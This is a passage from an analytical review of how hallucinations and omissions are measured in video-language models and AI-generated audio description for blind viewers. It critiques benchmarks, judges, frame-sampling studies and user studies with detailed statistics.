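The paper says that the two proprietary models hallucinate and omit "nearly half of the events", but the figures near one half are percentages of descriptions, not of events. Gemini omitted only 15.3% of the original events. A model that missed 15% of events at random would miss at least one of six events in about 62% of its descriptions.

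The rates also depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced GPT-4o as judge of the same descriptions, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions with an omission fell from 56.8% to 38.3%. The two judges' results had an overall correlation above 0.98, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Neither judge appeared to favour its own model family on hallucinations. GPT-4o found hallucinations in more of its own descriptions than in Gemini 2.5 Flash's, while Gemini 2.0 Flash found them in more of Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions (47.8%, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4o).

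These results alone do not show that the inserted clips caused any errors, because the models might have done just as badly on the original videos.

### Comparing the original, the clip and the composite

To measure the effect of the insertion, the researchers gave three open models eight frames from the original video, eight frames from the inserted clip, or a composite of the same eight original frames and one frame from the clip.

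| Model | Hallucinated events, original → composite | Original events omitted, original → composite | Inserted events omitted, clip alone → composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 48.3% → 52.3% | 76.4% → 79.2% | 80.8% → 90.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 46.3% → 47.9% | 69.9% → 67.8% | 68.4% → 83.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.9% → 26.6% | 52.2% → 46.9% | 56.0% → 58.4% |

Adding one frame raised the hallucination rate of all three models by 1.6 to 4 percentage points. The original frames were identical, so the insertion very likely caused the increase. *NOAH* treats this as direct evidence of a narrative prior, but a simpler explanation may be that the models described the inserted event badly because they had only a single frame of it.

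The same problem affects the last column. All three models omitted the inserted event more often in the composite, which is consistent with the idea that they leave out events that don't fit the story. But they were also shown one frame of the clip instead of eight, which could also explain the omissions. Giving the models that one frame on its own would have separated the two explanations.

Two of the three models omitted original events less often, which makes the results even harder to interpret. The paper suggests that a narrative prior may sometimes reinforce a model's understanding of the original content. That is possible, but if a narrative prior can explain both a rise and a fall in omissions, neither result is good evidence for it.

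The effects of similarity and position don't settle the question either. LLaVA-OneVision ignored the inserted clip more often when it closely resembled the rest of the video, whereas a model that drops whatever breaks the story should mostly drop clips that look out of place. Perhaps it treated a similar clip as part of the same scene.

For Video-LLaVA, position mattered more. Clips at the end often led to hallucinations and omissions of original events, while clips at the start or in the middle were more likely to go unmentioned. Uneven attention to frames could explain some of this. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) replaced frames with black ones to test which frames models rely on. Several models relied most on frames near the beginning or end of a video, though the pattern varied. A clip at the end could therefore have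 a large effect even if a model has no bias toward coherent stories.

The experiment shows that an unrelated clip can change how a model describes the rest of a video, but it is much weaker evidence that a preference for coherent stories causes the change.

### Spliced and naturally edited video

Another objection is that spliced videos are unnatural. *NOAH* acknowledges this but points out that television series and advertisements also cut between unrelated events.

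Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026), in *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models*, tested models on 256 long videos into which they had inserted advertisements and 150 YouTube videos whose creators had included sponsored segments. If a documentary about the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson contains a McDonald's advertisement, one question is whether Tyson is having McDonald's, and a control question is whether he is having ramen, which appears nowhere in the video. A model that tends to say yes will get both questions wrong, but a model that mixes up the advertisement with the documentary will get only the first wrong.

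With spliced advertisements, 11 models wrongly answered yes to an average of 26.5% of the mixing questions and 12.2% of the control questions. With real sponsored segments, the averages were 30.2% and 12.4%. Artificial splicing is therefore probably not the main cause of the mixing. However, the two sets contain different videos, and the test used yes/no questions instead of descriptions.

Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. On the real sponsored segments, Phi-4-Multimodal got 57.3% of the mixing questions wrong, while Qwen3-VL 8B got only 1.3% wrong. But Qwen3-VL also denied 36.7% of the events that did happen, so some of its success came from a tendency to say no.

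### Giving models more frames

Frame sampling is easier to test because researchers can change the number of frames without editing the video. *NOAH* did this with three models.

| Model | Frames | Hallucinated events | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 8 → 64 | 43.1% → 36.7% | 52.9% → 46.8% | 75.5% → 75.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 8 → 64 | 36.7% → 21.5% | 59.6% → 37.7% | 57.2% → 33.6% |
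| LLaVA-OneVision | 8 → 32 | 27.8% → 22.4% | 48.3% → 41.1% | 43.8% → 41.7% |

(The eight-frame figures for LLaVA-NeXT-Video match those from the second, more lenient judge, so they are not comparable with the other models' figures.)

All three models omitted fewer original events when given more frames. Hallucination also fell overall, although LLaVA-NeXT-Video hallucinated slightly less with 32 frames than with 64. The paper concludes that models rely more on narrative priors when they have fewer frames. However, fewer frames give a model less visual information about any video. To support the paper's conclusion, the gap between original and composite videos would have to widen as the number of frames fell.

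Rawal and colleagues varied the number of frames from 2 to 64 for five models on 50 ARGUS videos. Omission costs fell for all five, with reductions ranging from 1.8% for SmolVLM2 to 9.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Hallucination costs fell steadily for SmolVLM2 and two Gemini models. They rose and then returned to about where they started for MiniCPM-V-2.6, and fell and then rose at 64 frames for Qwen2.5-VL. With only 50 videos, some of the smaller changes could be noise.

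Newer results are also mixed. *Beneath the Scores* ran ARGUS on three newer systems with 16, 32 and 64 frames. VideoMind's hallucination cost stayed between 55% and 56%, and Video-R1's fell only from 68% to 67%. EVA, which can call tools to select frames, improved slightly with a limit of four tool calls and got slightly worse with a limit of six. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni-Captioner kept improving on *CapRiCorn-1K* as they added frames at a fixed resolution. The *CapRiCorn-1K* videos are up to ten minutes long, so extra frames probably show more new events than in the short ARGUS clips.

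More frames did not stop models from mixing up events in the advertisement tests. As Chew and colleagues increased the number of frames given to Qwen3.5 9B from 8 to 256, it became better at confirming events that did happen but no better at keeping the two segments apart. LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Molmo2 4B mixed up the segments more often with more frames, perhaps because the extra frames showed more of the advertisement.

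Researchers have proposed several explanations for why extra frames can increase errors. Rawal and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to separate relevant details from irrelevant ones, or that limits on attention and memory may force them to fill gaps by guessing. *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (2025) also found that performance improved at first and then declined as frames were added, and suggests that models do worse when they receive many more frames than they did in training. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same model with different numbers of frames and checking whether the decline starts at a higher frame count in the copies trained with more frames.

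For now, developers should try several frame counts on their own clips. *MoHallBench* (2026), a test of errors about motion, uses 32 frames because performance usually peaks between 16 and 32. That range may be too low for long videos.

### Proposed causes and the evidence for them

In their survey, Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into distorted events and fabricated events, and propose a main cause for each. They attribute distorted events mostly to a weak representation of time. Encoders designed for still images and connectors that pool information across frames can both discard signs of motion. In long videos, models may also confuse people with one another. They attribute fabricated events mainly to weak visual grounding, where the model relies more on expectations from training, or on a prominent soundtrack, than on what is on screen.

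These explanations come from a review of other studies, and the evidence for them is uneven. The *INFACT* results with shuffled and reversed frames support the idea that models make poor use of frame order, but they don't show whether the encoder, the connector or the language model causes the problem. Replacing only the encoder and retraining the model on the same data would better test the encoder's role.

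Attempts to reduce errors provide some evidence about grounding. One method in the survey, TCD, compares a model's predictions for the real video with its predictions for shuffled frames, then reduces the influence of the shuffled-frame predictions. This raised the accuracy of a model called VILA by 3.2% without retraining it. Some of VILA's errors therefore probably came from expectations that did not depend on the order of events, but the gain was small and most errors remain unexplained. Methods that retrain a model can produce larger gains, but they often change its training data and objective together, which makes the cause of the gains harder to identify.

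The survey covers the causes of omissions in less detail. The most direct evidence comes from the frame-count experiments, in which adding frames reduced omissions in most of the models tested.

There is also good evidence that looking at the wrong part of a long video causes errors. *Beneath the Scores* tested three systems on 2,522 questions about videos with a median length of 26 minutes. The part needed to answer a question usually lasted about ten seconds. Showing the systems that part instead of a random clip of the same length raised their accuracy by 17 to 18 percentage points. Expanding the correct clip to eight times its length reduced accuracy only slightly, so finding roughly the right place was enough.

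The paper also concludes that wrong evidence does more harm than missing evidence, but its results here are less clear. Removing three-quarters of the frames from the correct stretch lowered EVA's accuracy by 5.7 points, and replacing them with frames from elsewhere in the video lowered it by 6.7. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the difference is too small to mean much. The gap was larger for Video-R1, whose accuracy fell by 1.7 and 4.3 points, but those margins also overlap.

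These experiments tested question answering, whereas describing a whole video doesn't depend on finding one correct segment. The results are most relevant to systems that choose which parts of a video to load before describing it, as several newer Gemini models can.

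## Judging audio description for blind viewers

Most of the scores described so far go up when a description covers more of a reference. That makes little sense for audio description, because the describer has to fit the description into gaps in the dialogue and leave out most of what is visible.

### What a describer can leave out

*REFRAMED* (Sterner, Lapata and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional describers speak at about 200 words per minute in the films it analysed. At that speed, a four-second gap in the kitchen clip has room for about 13 words. A describer might write: "She runs out. The kettle boils over and the burner stays on." This covers only three of the ten claims on the earlier list, a recall of 30%, but it may be the best use of the gap. Listeners have what they need if the film then cuts to a house on fire, but they might not if it cuts to a neighbour telling the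 police about a woman in a green coat, because the description doesn't mention the coat.

An omission is an error only if it leaves the listener unable to follow the story, and judging that can require watching the whole film. Prominence on screen is a poor guide to what a description can omit. In the last scene of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, Lisbeth arrives with a present for Mikael and sees him leave with another woman. The couple are visible only from a distance, but the scene makes no sense without them.

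The soundtrack also affects what a describer should include. Listeners can hear a phone ring, so the description doesn't need to mention it. Timing is looser than in other uses of video description. Sterner and colleagues found that professionals usually mention something within ten seconds of its appearance, but not always at the same moment, because the nearest gap in the dialogue may come earlier or later. A three-second delay may therefore be deliberate, though it would spoil an automatic edit.

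### The Zurich study of film scripts

The University of Zurich study by Rios and colleagues gives the most detailed count of errors. It covers five films in German and five in Italian, with human-written scripts from SWISS TXT, a subsidiary of the Swiss public broadcaster.

Two AI pipelines wrote alternative scripts for the same films. In each pipeline, a video model wrote detailed notes on the action, and a language model condensed them to fit the available time. One pipeline used GPT-4o for both steps, and the other used two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3 14B. Both pipelines received the start and end times of the human descriptions, so the timing was already set.

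Two professional describers from SWISS TXT, one per language, judged the results. Neither had worked on the films. They watched each clip with three consecutive descriptions, without knowing the source or that people had written some of the scripts. They gave each description one to five stars and marked its errors using a set of 24 tags covering content, language, coherence and characters. Each source contributed 240 descriptions per language.

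| Source | Errors per description, Italian | Average stars, Italian | Errors per description, German | Average stars, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

(The German results exclude 32 human passages that translated foreign dialogue and did not describe anything. The paper gives the German human scripts an average of 4.1 stars, but its own counts give 4.5 once those passages are out.)

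These figures include errors that are not false statements. About a quarter of the errors in the Italian AI scripts were poor grammar or phrasing carried over from English. Seven of the tags mark something as wrong or unrelated to the clip, such as a wrong action or character. If only those tags are counted, GPT-4o's Italian scripts had about 0.8 errors per description, Qwen's had 1.3 and the human describers' had 0.1.

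The raters tagged only about one in ten of GPT-4o's Italian descriptions and one in twenty of its German ones as missing content. The true figures may be higher, because the raters saw short clips and could not tell whether a missing detail would matter later in the film. The tag also covers descriptions too vague to be useful, such as "she holds an object". Both AI pipelines were often vague. In Italian, GPT-4o used generic words such as "someone" or "thing" about eight times as often as the human describers did. Qwen's scripts were also more than 40% longer than the human ones and tended to be too long for the available time.

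### Which errors cost the most

Rios and colleagues also calculated how much lower the star rating was, on average, when a description had a particular error.

| Language | Largest drops in rating | Smallest drops in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | Bad description of a character (1.28), unrelated content (1.27), action attributed to the wrong person (1.23) | Full name where one name would do (0.58), information obvious from the sound (0.40), missing on-screen text (0.32) |
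| German | Missing character name (1.91), wrong action (1.73), gap in context (1.56) | Wrong pronoun (0.88), missing content (0.77), missing on-screen text (0.57) |

The figure for missing names in German comes from only five cases, whereas 161 German descriptions had a wrong action. Many descriptions had several errors, so a drop in rating linked to one error may be partly due to the others. Missing content has a surprisingly small effect in German, possibly because the raters could see the event that the description left out. A listener who couldn't see it might rate such descriptions lower.

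The raters judged some descriptions twice. Their star ratings were fairly consistent, with a kappa of 0.72 in Italian and 0.80 in German. Individual tags were much less consistent, with a kappa for "wrong action" of 0.26 in Italian and 0.45 in German, and for "contextual gap" of only 0.04 in German. The ranking of the three sources is therefore much more reliable than the ranking of error types.

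Each language had only one rater, so the study can't show whether the Italian scripts were worse or the Italian rater was stricter. The error tags also follow the guidelines of the company that produced the human scripts, which may have favored those scripts, though probably not enough to explain differences this large. A bigger limitation is that newer releases had already replaced the models by the time the paper appeared, so its error rates apply to an earlier generation.

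### Asking questions about the film

Error tags apply to individual lines, so they don't measure whether a listener can follow the whole story. Researchers can test this by giving a reader only the description and asking questions about the film. The reader is usually a language model, which can answer thousands of questions for little money.

*StoryTeller* (Hahm, Dinh and Jin, 2026) introduces StoryAD-QA, a test with 2,574 five-option multiple-choice questions about ten films. Gemini models generated the questions from the video, and people checked them. Gemini 3 Flash then answered them using only the description.

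Some questions concern a single stretch of 30 to 240 seconds, while others concern a 30-second clip but refer to something that happened before it. In one example, a man has a haircut and then lights a cigarette outside the building. The answering model receives only the description of the later clip, so a good description has to link that clip to the haircut.

| Description | Questions about one stretch | Questions that refer to the previous 30 seconds |
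|---|---|---|
| Professional script | 95.3–99.5% | 82.8% |
| StoryTeller, the system introduced with the test | 89.2–97.2% | 75.4% |
| AutoAD-Zero, an earlier system | 83.0–91.7% | 66.2% |

A wrong answer with the professional script doesn't mean the script has an error, because the questions come from the video and may concern a detail the describer had good reason to leave out. The table also doesn't show how much of StoryTeller's lead comes from its method, because StoryTeller used a newer video model. When it used the same video model as AutoAD-Zero, its lead on 30-second stretches fell from 5.2 points to 1.9.

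Reviewers also checked the answer keys and, in the first round, confirmed only 70% to 83% of the marked answers, depending on the group of questions. The researchers discarded every question that failed a check and had a stronger model write replacements.

### What two professionals both mention

Sterner and colleagues took more care to ask only about things worth describing. They used films that have separate American and British audio descriptions, and had a language model write questions from those scripts. They kept a question only if another version of the model could answer it from either script but got it wrong without the relevant passage. Only 5,560 of the 58,681 questions passed both this test and a check on timing.

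The discarded questions also suggest that two experts describing the same film choose quite different details. At one stage, the researchers had 20,829 questions that depended on a particular passage in one professional script, and the model could answer only 40% of them from the other script. A single professional script is therefore a poor guide to what a description must contain.

The researchers tested two AI models by giving them the muted video, its subtitles and a list of gaps in the dialogue. The models had to decide what to describe and when. A stricter score counts a correct answer only if the passage supporting it comes within ten seconds of the corresponding passage in the professional description.

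| Text given to the answering model | Correct answers | Correct answers with the right timing |
|---|---|---|
| Script by a third professional | 69.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, given ten minutes of film at a time | 43.9% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given ten minutes of film at a time | 42.3% | 16.4% |
| No description | 41.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the whole film | 40.1% | 10.6% |
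| Qwen 3.5, given the whole film | 40.0% | 9.4% |
| Random descriptions from other films | 34.1% | 2.3% |

Random guessing would get 20% of the questions right, but the answering model got 41.4% right without any description by relying on common sense and what it already knew about films. The AI descriptions hardly improved on that. Random descriptions lowered the score, so irrelevant text can be worse than no text.

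The gap between the AI systems and the professional is large, but its exact size is uncertain because only one of the ten films had a third script. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 are fairly small models, so stronger ones may do better.

Scores on StoryAD-QA and REFRAMED are not comparable. AutoAD-Zero scored at least 83% on StoryAD-QA's questions about a single stretch of film but only 34.7% in REFRAMED, although their films overlap heavily. Much of this difference is probably because REFRAMED removed questions that the answering model could get right without the relevant passage. The main StoryAD-QA results don't include a score for an empty description, so it is hard to tell how much of the 83% is due to the description.

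### What a wrong answer means

One REFRAMED question concerns a 12-second gap in *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, in which Moody, a new teacher with a large false eye, enters the hall. The question is whom the eye lingers on, and the answer is Harry. Both professional scripts include this moment, which hints that Moody is a villain in disguise. Qwen's description mentions the eye but not Harry, and wrongly has Moody sitting down. Gemini's description calls Moody Filch, who is another character.

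With either AI description, a wrong answer would show that something failed, but not why. Qwen left out the important fact, while Gemini also named the wrong person. In other cases, the description may be fine, but the answering model may have missed an inference that a person would make, or the answer key may be wrong. A right answer is also ambiguous, because someone who knows only that this is a Harry Potter film might well guess Harry. Qwen's false statement about Moody sitting down would not affect the score, because no question about the eye can detect it.

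An "unanswerable" option, like the one in VCapsBench, would help separate omissions from false statements. Evaluators could also give the answering models the dialogue, which blind viewers hear but neither test provides.

### Factual television and online video

The Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), a British charity, commissioned the University of Surrey to study AI-written audio description for television. RNIB wanted to find out whether AI could help extend audio description to more genres, formats and platforms (*Exploring AI-generated audio description*, 2025). The project covered factual programmes and involved blind and partially sighted audiences (RNIB Connect Radio, *RNIB Accessible Media Symposium*).

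The Surrey researchers called for robust ways to evaluate these descriptions and for tests on longer programmes. RNIB concluded that AI could widen access but needs more work before anyone can rely on it. Factual programmes may also need different priorities from films. Missing on-screen text had the least effect on ratings in the Zurich study, but viewers of a cookery programme may need the quantities shown on screen.

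For *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) collected 433 YouTube videos averaging five minutes. Pairs of professionals, one sighted and one blind, wrote the reference descriptions. They rejected 92 of the 557 candidate videos because speech or subtitles left no room for narration.

Nine models then described 101 of the videos. The researchers turned each script into speech and measured how well it fitted the soundtrack. The table shows five of the models. The priority score, from 0 to 1, measures the extent to which a script's lines describe events from a list of important events. The distance is the average time between a line and the event it describes.

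| Model | Priority score | Distance from the event | Time spent talking over speech, per video | Average remaining silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 3.0 s | 0.3 s | 4.9 s |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.79 | 2.7 s | 30.5 s | 9.5 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 5.0 s | 8.9 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.59 | 20.5 s | 12.9 s | 10.4 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 22.6 s | 11.1 s | 14.9 s |

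Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus described events close to when they happened but talked over speech for half a minute per video. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never talked over speech, partly because its descriptions were short. Gemini 2.5 Flash talked over speech for 59 seconds per video when the prompt gave general guidelines for audio description, and for 13 seconds when the prompt also included a timed transcript and a word limit for each gap in the speech.

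The priority score is less trustworthy than the measurements of overlap and silence. Gemini 2.5 Flash compiled the list of important events, and on a separate set of videos it scored 0.76, slightly above the professional describers' 0.73. Venugopalan and colleagues explain that the list misses small actions the professionals noticed, such as a truck braking. The score also doesn't fall when a script leaves out an important event.

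Eight sighted raters scored some of the descriptions on 11 qualities. They agreed more on timing (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72) than on accuracy (0.55) or coverage of important events (0.54), so timing is evidently easier to judge.

### Ratings from blind listeners and specialists

Seven blind and low-vision people each compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions of four videos with the professional ones, without knowing which was which. They preferred the professional version in 15 of the 28 comparisons, close to an even split. They also rated it significantly higher for accuracy, but they could not check it against the picture. Venugopalan and colleagues point out that people who cannot see a video judge accuracy by whether the narration is plausible and consistent.

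It is reasonable for listeners to judge a description by how natural it sounds, but this is a poor test of whether it is true. In the kitchen clip, the false statement "she pours a cup of tea" sounds natural after "she fills a kettle", while the true statement that she runs out and leaves the burner on sounds less likely.

This also makes it hard to use listeners' ratings to check automatic scores. When a language model scored accuracy by comparing the descriptions with human ones, its scores correlated at −0.26 with the listeners' ratings. When a model compared the descriptions with the video and transcript, the correlation was 0.24. The paper presents this as an improvement, but with only 28 ratings, neither figure is reliably different from zero. Even a high correlation would mainly show that the automatic score is higher for descriptions that sound accurate.

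*VideoA11y* (Li, Padmanabhuni et al., 2025), an earlier and larger study, illustrates the problem. The study gave GPT-4V 42 guidelines for audio description. Forty blind and low-vision people each compared GPT-4V's descriptions of five videos with ones by untrained human annotators. They chose the AI version in 180 of 200 comparisons and rated its accuracy at 8.09 out of 10, versus 5.59 for the human version.

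Participants strongly preferred the AI descriptions, but the human descriptions were a weak baseline. They came from general video datasets and averaged 20 words, compared with 52 for the AI versions. GPT-4V had also received the human text and could correct or expand it. One participant liked an AI description because it said a man was crying "playfully", which the human version had not mentioned. That detail may be right, but the participant knew it only from the description.

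Sighted specialists can check such details. In another part of the study, seven professional describers compared GPT-4V's descriptions of 47 videos with ones that members of the research team wrote using the same guidelines. They preferred the AI version for 33 videos and rated it higher on average for accuracy, although the difference was not statistically significant. None of the seven could tell which texts came from the AI. They praised its visual detail and choice of words, so their preferences reflect style as well as accuracy. These descriptions averaged about 130 words for videos of around five minutes, and the comparison did not test whether they would fit between lines of speech.

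In *ADX3*, Do, Barajas and colleagues (2026) had seven specialists review drafts by Qwen2.5-VL, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers used specialists because the task required both knowledge of accessibility and the ability to verify visual detail. They concluded that the models could produce "good" descriptions but that "excellent" ones needed human editing. Authoring tools such as ADCanvas and DescribePro are based on the same idea. ADx3 can pause a video when essential information doesn't fit into a gap in the dialogue, which makes leaving that information out harder to justify.

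Blind listeners are still the best judges of whether narration is clear, well paced and pleasant to hear. Evaluators can also test whether a description works by asking these listeners what happened in the scene instead of how accurate the description seemed. If several listeners think the woman in the kitchen scene turned off the burner, a sighted reviewer can check whether the script said so, left the burner out, or mentioned it in a line that the dialogue drowned out.

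## Accuracy in studies of real authoring

Blind and low-vision people write audio description as well as listen to it, often with a sighted partner who answers questions about the picture. Several research teams have built tools in which a video model does part of the partner's job. Studies of these tools record what people ask for when writing a description, which benchmarks rarely do. But the researchers mostly wanted to learn how people work with AI, so their accuracy figures need careful reading.

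### Twelve creators and three short videos

The fullest example is the user study in *ADCanvas*, from the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Of the twelve blind or low-vision participants, seven had worked professionally on audio description and five made their own videos. They used a script editor designed for screen readers, with a chat panel where they could ask about the video or have the system write and change lines. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the chat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the initial scripts.

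Participants had 70 minutes for three tasks:

| Video | Length | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe for a mug cake | 2 min | A complete AI-written script to check and improve |
| Short film about objects that look like faces | 1 min | Timed gaps with no text |
| Nature documentary clip | 1 min 12 s | A blank page |

Two of the authors later coded the system's 202 logged responses independently and then settled their disagreements, but the paper gives no agreement figure. Of 68 answers to visual questions, four contained something false (5.9%). Of the other 134 responses, 18 did not match what the participant had asked for (13.4%).

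Most of the 18 mismatches were actions that went beyond the request, such as changing the script when the participant had only asked a question. These actions are annoying for a writer, but they aren't false statements about the video. The combined figure of 22 errors in 202 responses (10.9%) therefore mixes two different problems. The split is also slightly unclear, because if some of the mismatches were replies to visual questions, the researchers may not have checked them for false statements.

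The authors acknowledge that their figures do not measure how comprehensive or detailed the scene descriptions were. An answer that left out the most important thing in the scene would count as error-free if the rest was true, and a refusal would also count as error-free. When one participant asked about a man's ethnicity, the model declined to answer, and the participant had to ask about skin tone instead.

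The study also gives no accuracy score for the scripts. All 12 participants started the first task with an AI-written script, but the paper doesn't report how many of its lines were false, how many false lines participants corrected, or how many remained at the end. The 5.9% figure is weak evidence about the drafts because it comes from the chat, and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the drafts.

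Ten of the 12 participants rated the tool 7 out of 7 for usefulness, and the other two rated it 6. These ratings are good evidence that the tool made the work easier, but the participants could not check the scripts by eye.

### What four errors in 68 answers can show

The authors conclude that current models can answer visual questions with high accuracy. The main problem with the study is its small sample. A lesser problem is that all four authors work at least partly for Google, and the models are Google's.

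The exact 95% interval for 4 errors in 68 answers runs from the lowest true error rate that could plausibly produce at least four errors, $p_L$, to the highest that could plausibly produce no more than four, $p_U$:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{68}\binom{68}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{68-k}=0.025$$

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{68}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{68-k}=0.025$$

The solutions are 1.6% and 14.4%. The true rate could therefore be about one error in 60 answers or one in seven.

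Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the 68 answers as independent, but they came from 12 people asking about the same three clips, and some people asked the same question more than once. If the model misreads an object in the recipe video, several participants may get the same wrong answer. Suppose answers about the same clip have a correlation of only 0.05. With about 23 answers per clip, the 68 answers would carry as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 1% to 20%.

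The sample is also too small to compare models. If another model had made eight errors in 68 answers, that would be twice as many, but two equally accurate models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time by chance.

A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each model to tell an error rate of 6% from one of 12%:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0564+0.1056)}{0.0036} \approx 353$$

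Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 12 participants produced fewer than six visual answers each, so 353 answers would take about 62 participants per model at that rate.

The data make it unlikely that the chat was wrong a quarter of the time on these clips. But the clips were short, with little dialogue and clear pauses, so longer or busier videos could give a different result.

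### Why the researchers did not compare models

*ADCanvas* does not benchmark accuracy systematically. It instead reports "observed correctness from in-situ use", which is the share of outputs logged while people used the system that reviewers later judged correct. For the visual questions, this was 64 out of 68, or 94.1%.

There are several plausible reasons to settle for this measure, though the authors give only some of them:

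| Reason | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|
| The research questions are about workflow, interaction design and creators' views | Stated |
| The main contributions are a concept and an interface that do not depend on a particular model | Stated |
| New models may replace the tested one before publication | Partly stated: the authors expect their designs to stay relevant as models improve |
| Each person asks different questions, so groups using different models would not take the same test | Inferred |
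| The tool has its models built in, and testing others would require more two-hour sessions | Inferred |
| Someone would have to watch the video and write a correct answer to every request | Inferred |

These are good reasons not to compare models during live sessions, but researchers could still compare them afterwards with the logged requests. The authors call for research on how different models perform.

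### Edits are a poor measure of truth

Other authoring studies record how people change AI-written text, but those changes do not necessarily measure accuracy. In *DescribePro* (Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues, 2025), nine professional and nine novice describers edited audio description with help from GPT-4o. They could tell the model to revise one or more lines, then accept or reject each revision. Professionals accepted 72.8% of the revisions and novices 60.1%.

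Acceptance mostly shows whether a revision did what the describer wanted. Many of the instructions concerned style, such as making verbs active or shortening the text, so a describer could accept a false revision or reject a true one for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of accuracy, because not every change corrects an error. Participants made an average of 136.7 single-character changes per description when they started from human-edited drafts, but only 51.4 when they started from AI drafts. To explain the difference, Cheema and colleagues suggest that the human-edited drafts may have been wordier, since the research team members who prepared them were not professional describers.

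The study has no factual accuracy score for either kind of draft. One professional worried that an editor could miss an inaccuracy because it is hard to keep track of a text "when it didn't come from your own mind".

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) reports errors that editors missed in this way. Thirty novices worked on five two-minute videos. Each wrote one description from scratch, edited two drafts made with only the instruction "describe the scene", and edited two drafts from GenAD, which also gives the model professional guidelines, the soundtrack's transcript and its own descriptions of earlier scenes.

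GPT-5.6 Sol first classified why participants had deleted lines, and two people checked every label. Participants deleted 55 lines from the GenAD drafts, none of them for being untrue. They deleted 664 lines from the simpler drafts, and 19 of those were untrue. These figures alone would suggest that the GenAD drafts contained no false statements.

Most editors failed to correct two errors in GenAD drafts, even though they could watch the video as they worked. The draft for an origami video said to turn the paper 45 degrees, when the video showed a 90-degree turn, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. The draft for a neuroscience video described a circle as being around the wrong part of a neuron. Only two of 15 editors changed that line, and one of them only removed the word "center".

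The study also shows how a draft can lead people to repeat its omissions. In a recipe video, both AI drafts left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Of the participants who wrote from scratch, 14 of 16 included it, compared with five of the eight who edited the GenAD draft and one of the six who edited the simpler draft. This is one detail in one video, but it provides a comparison between people with and without a draft, which CaptionBench lacked.

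Editors can also introduce errors. One participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce. The original wording had come from the video's YouTube description, which the participant could not see.

Time savings also don't show that the drafts are accurate. For the easier videos, editing a GenAD draft took about 14 minutes, compared with 38 minutes for writing from scratch. In an earlier study by Yuksel and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, volunteers also worked faster from AI drafts, even though describers rated the drafts' accuracy as only neutral.

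*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a study of journalists who turned articles into short videos, had a more useful measure. Separately from other errors, it counted those that AI had introduced and creators had accepted without noticing. Studies of audio description could do the same, as long as someone checks the finished script against the video.

### A better way to score logged answers

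The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used photographs, but its scoring would also work for video. Participants asked the GPT-4o app 626 questions. Researchers judged that 549 of them could be answered from the photo, and sorted the responses into seven categories. The table combines the last two.

| Response | Share of the 549 questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 6.4% |
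| Partly false | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 4.0% |

This scheme separates false statements from omissions and refusals. The app's reported 22.2% error rate is the sum of the "partly false" and "entirely false" rows.

That rate is almost four times the 5.9% in *ADCanvas*, but this does not show that GPT-4o was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The diary participants took their own photos, and more than a quarter of their questions asked the app to read text or interpret graphics. Of the responses to those questions, 34.6% contained something false. An overall error rate therefore depends heavily on which questions people ask.

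The diary study's main gap is that the researchers did not check the correctness of responses to the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photos. A confident answer to such a question is the kind of mistake that a blind user would struggle to notice.

### What people ask, and what they don't

Logged requests have an advantage over benchmark questions because they come from people who need the answers. In the *ADCanvas* sessions, participants asked whether a mug had anything written on it, how fast someone was mixing the batter, and how the batter's texture had changed since before the flour went in. Someone writing benchmark questions could easily overlook these details. Many requests also depended on the time in the video, the line the person was editing, or an earlier answer.

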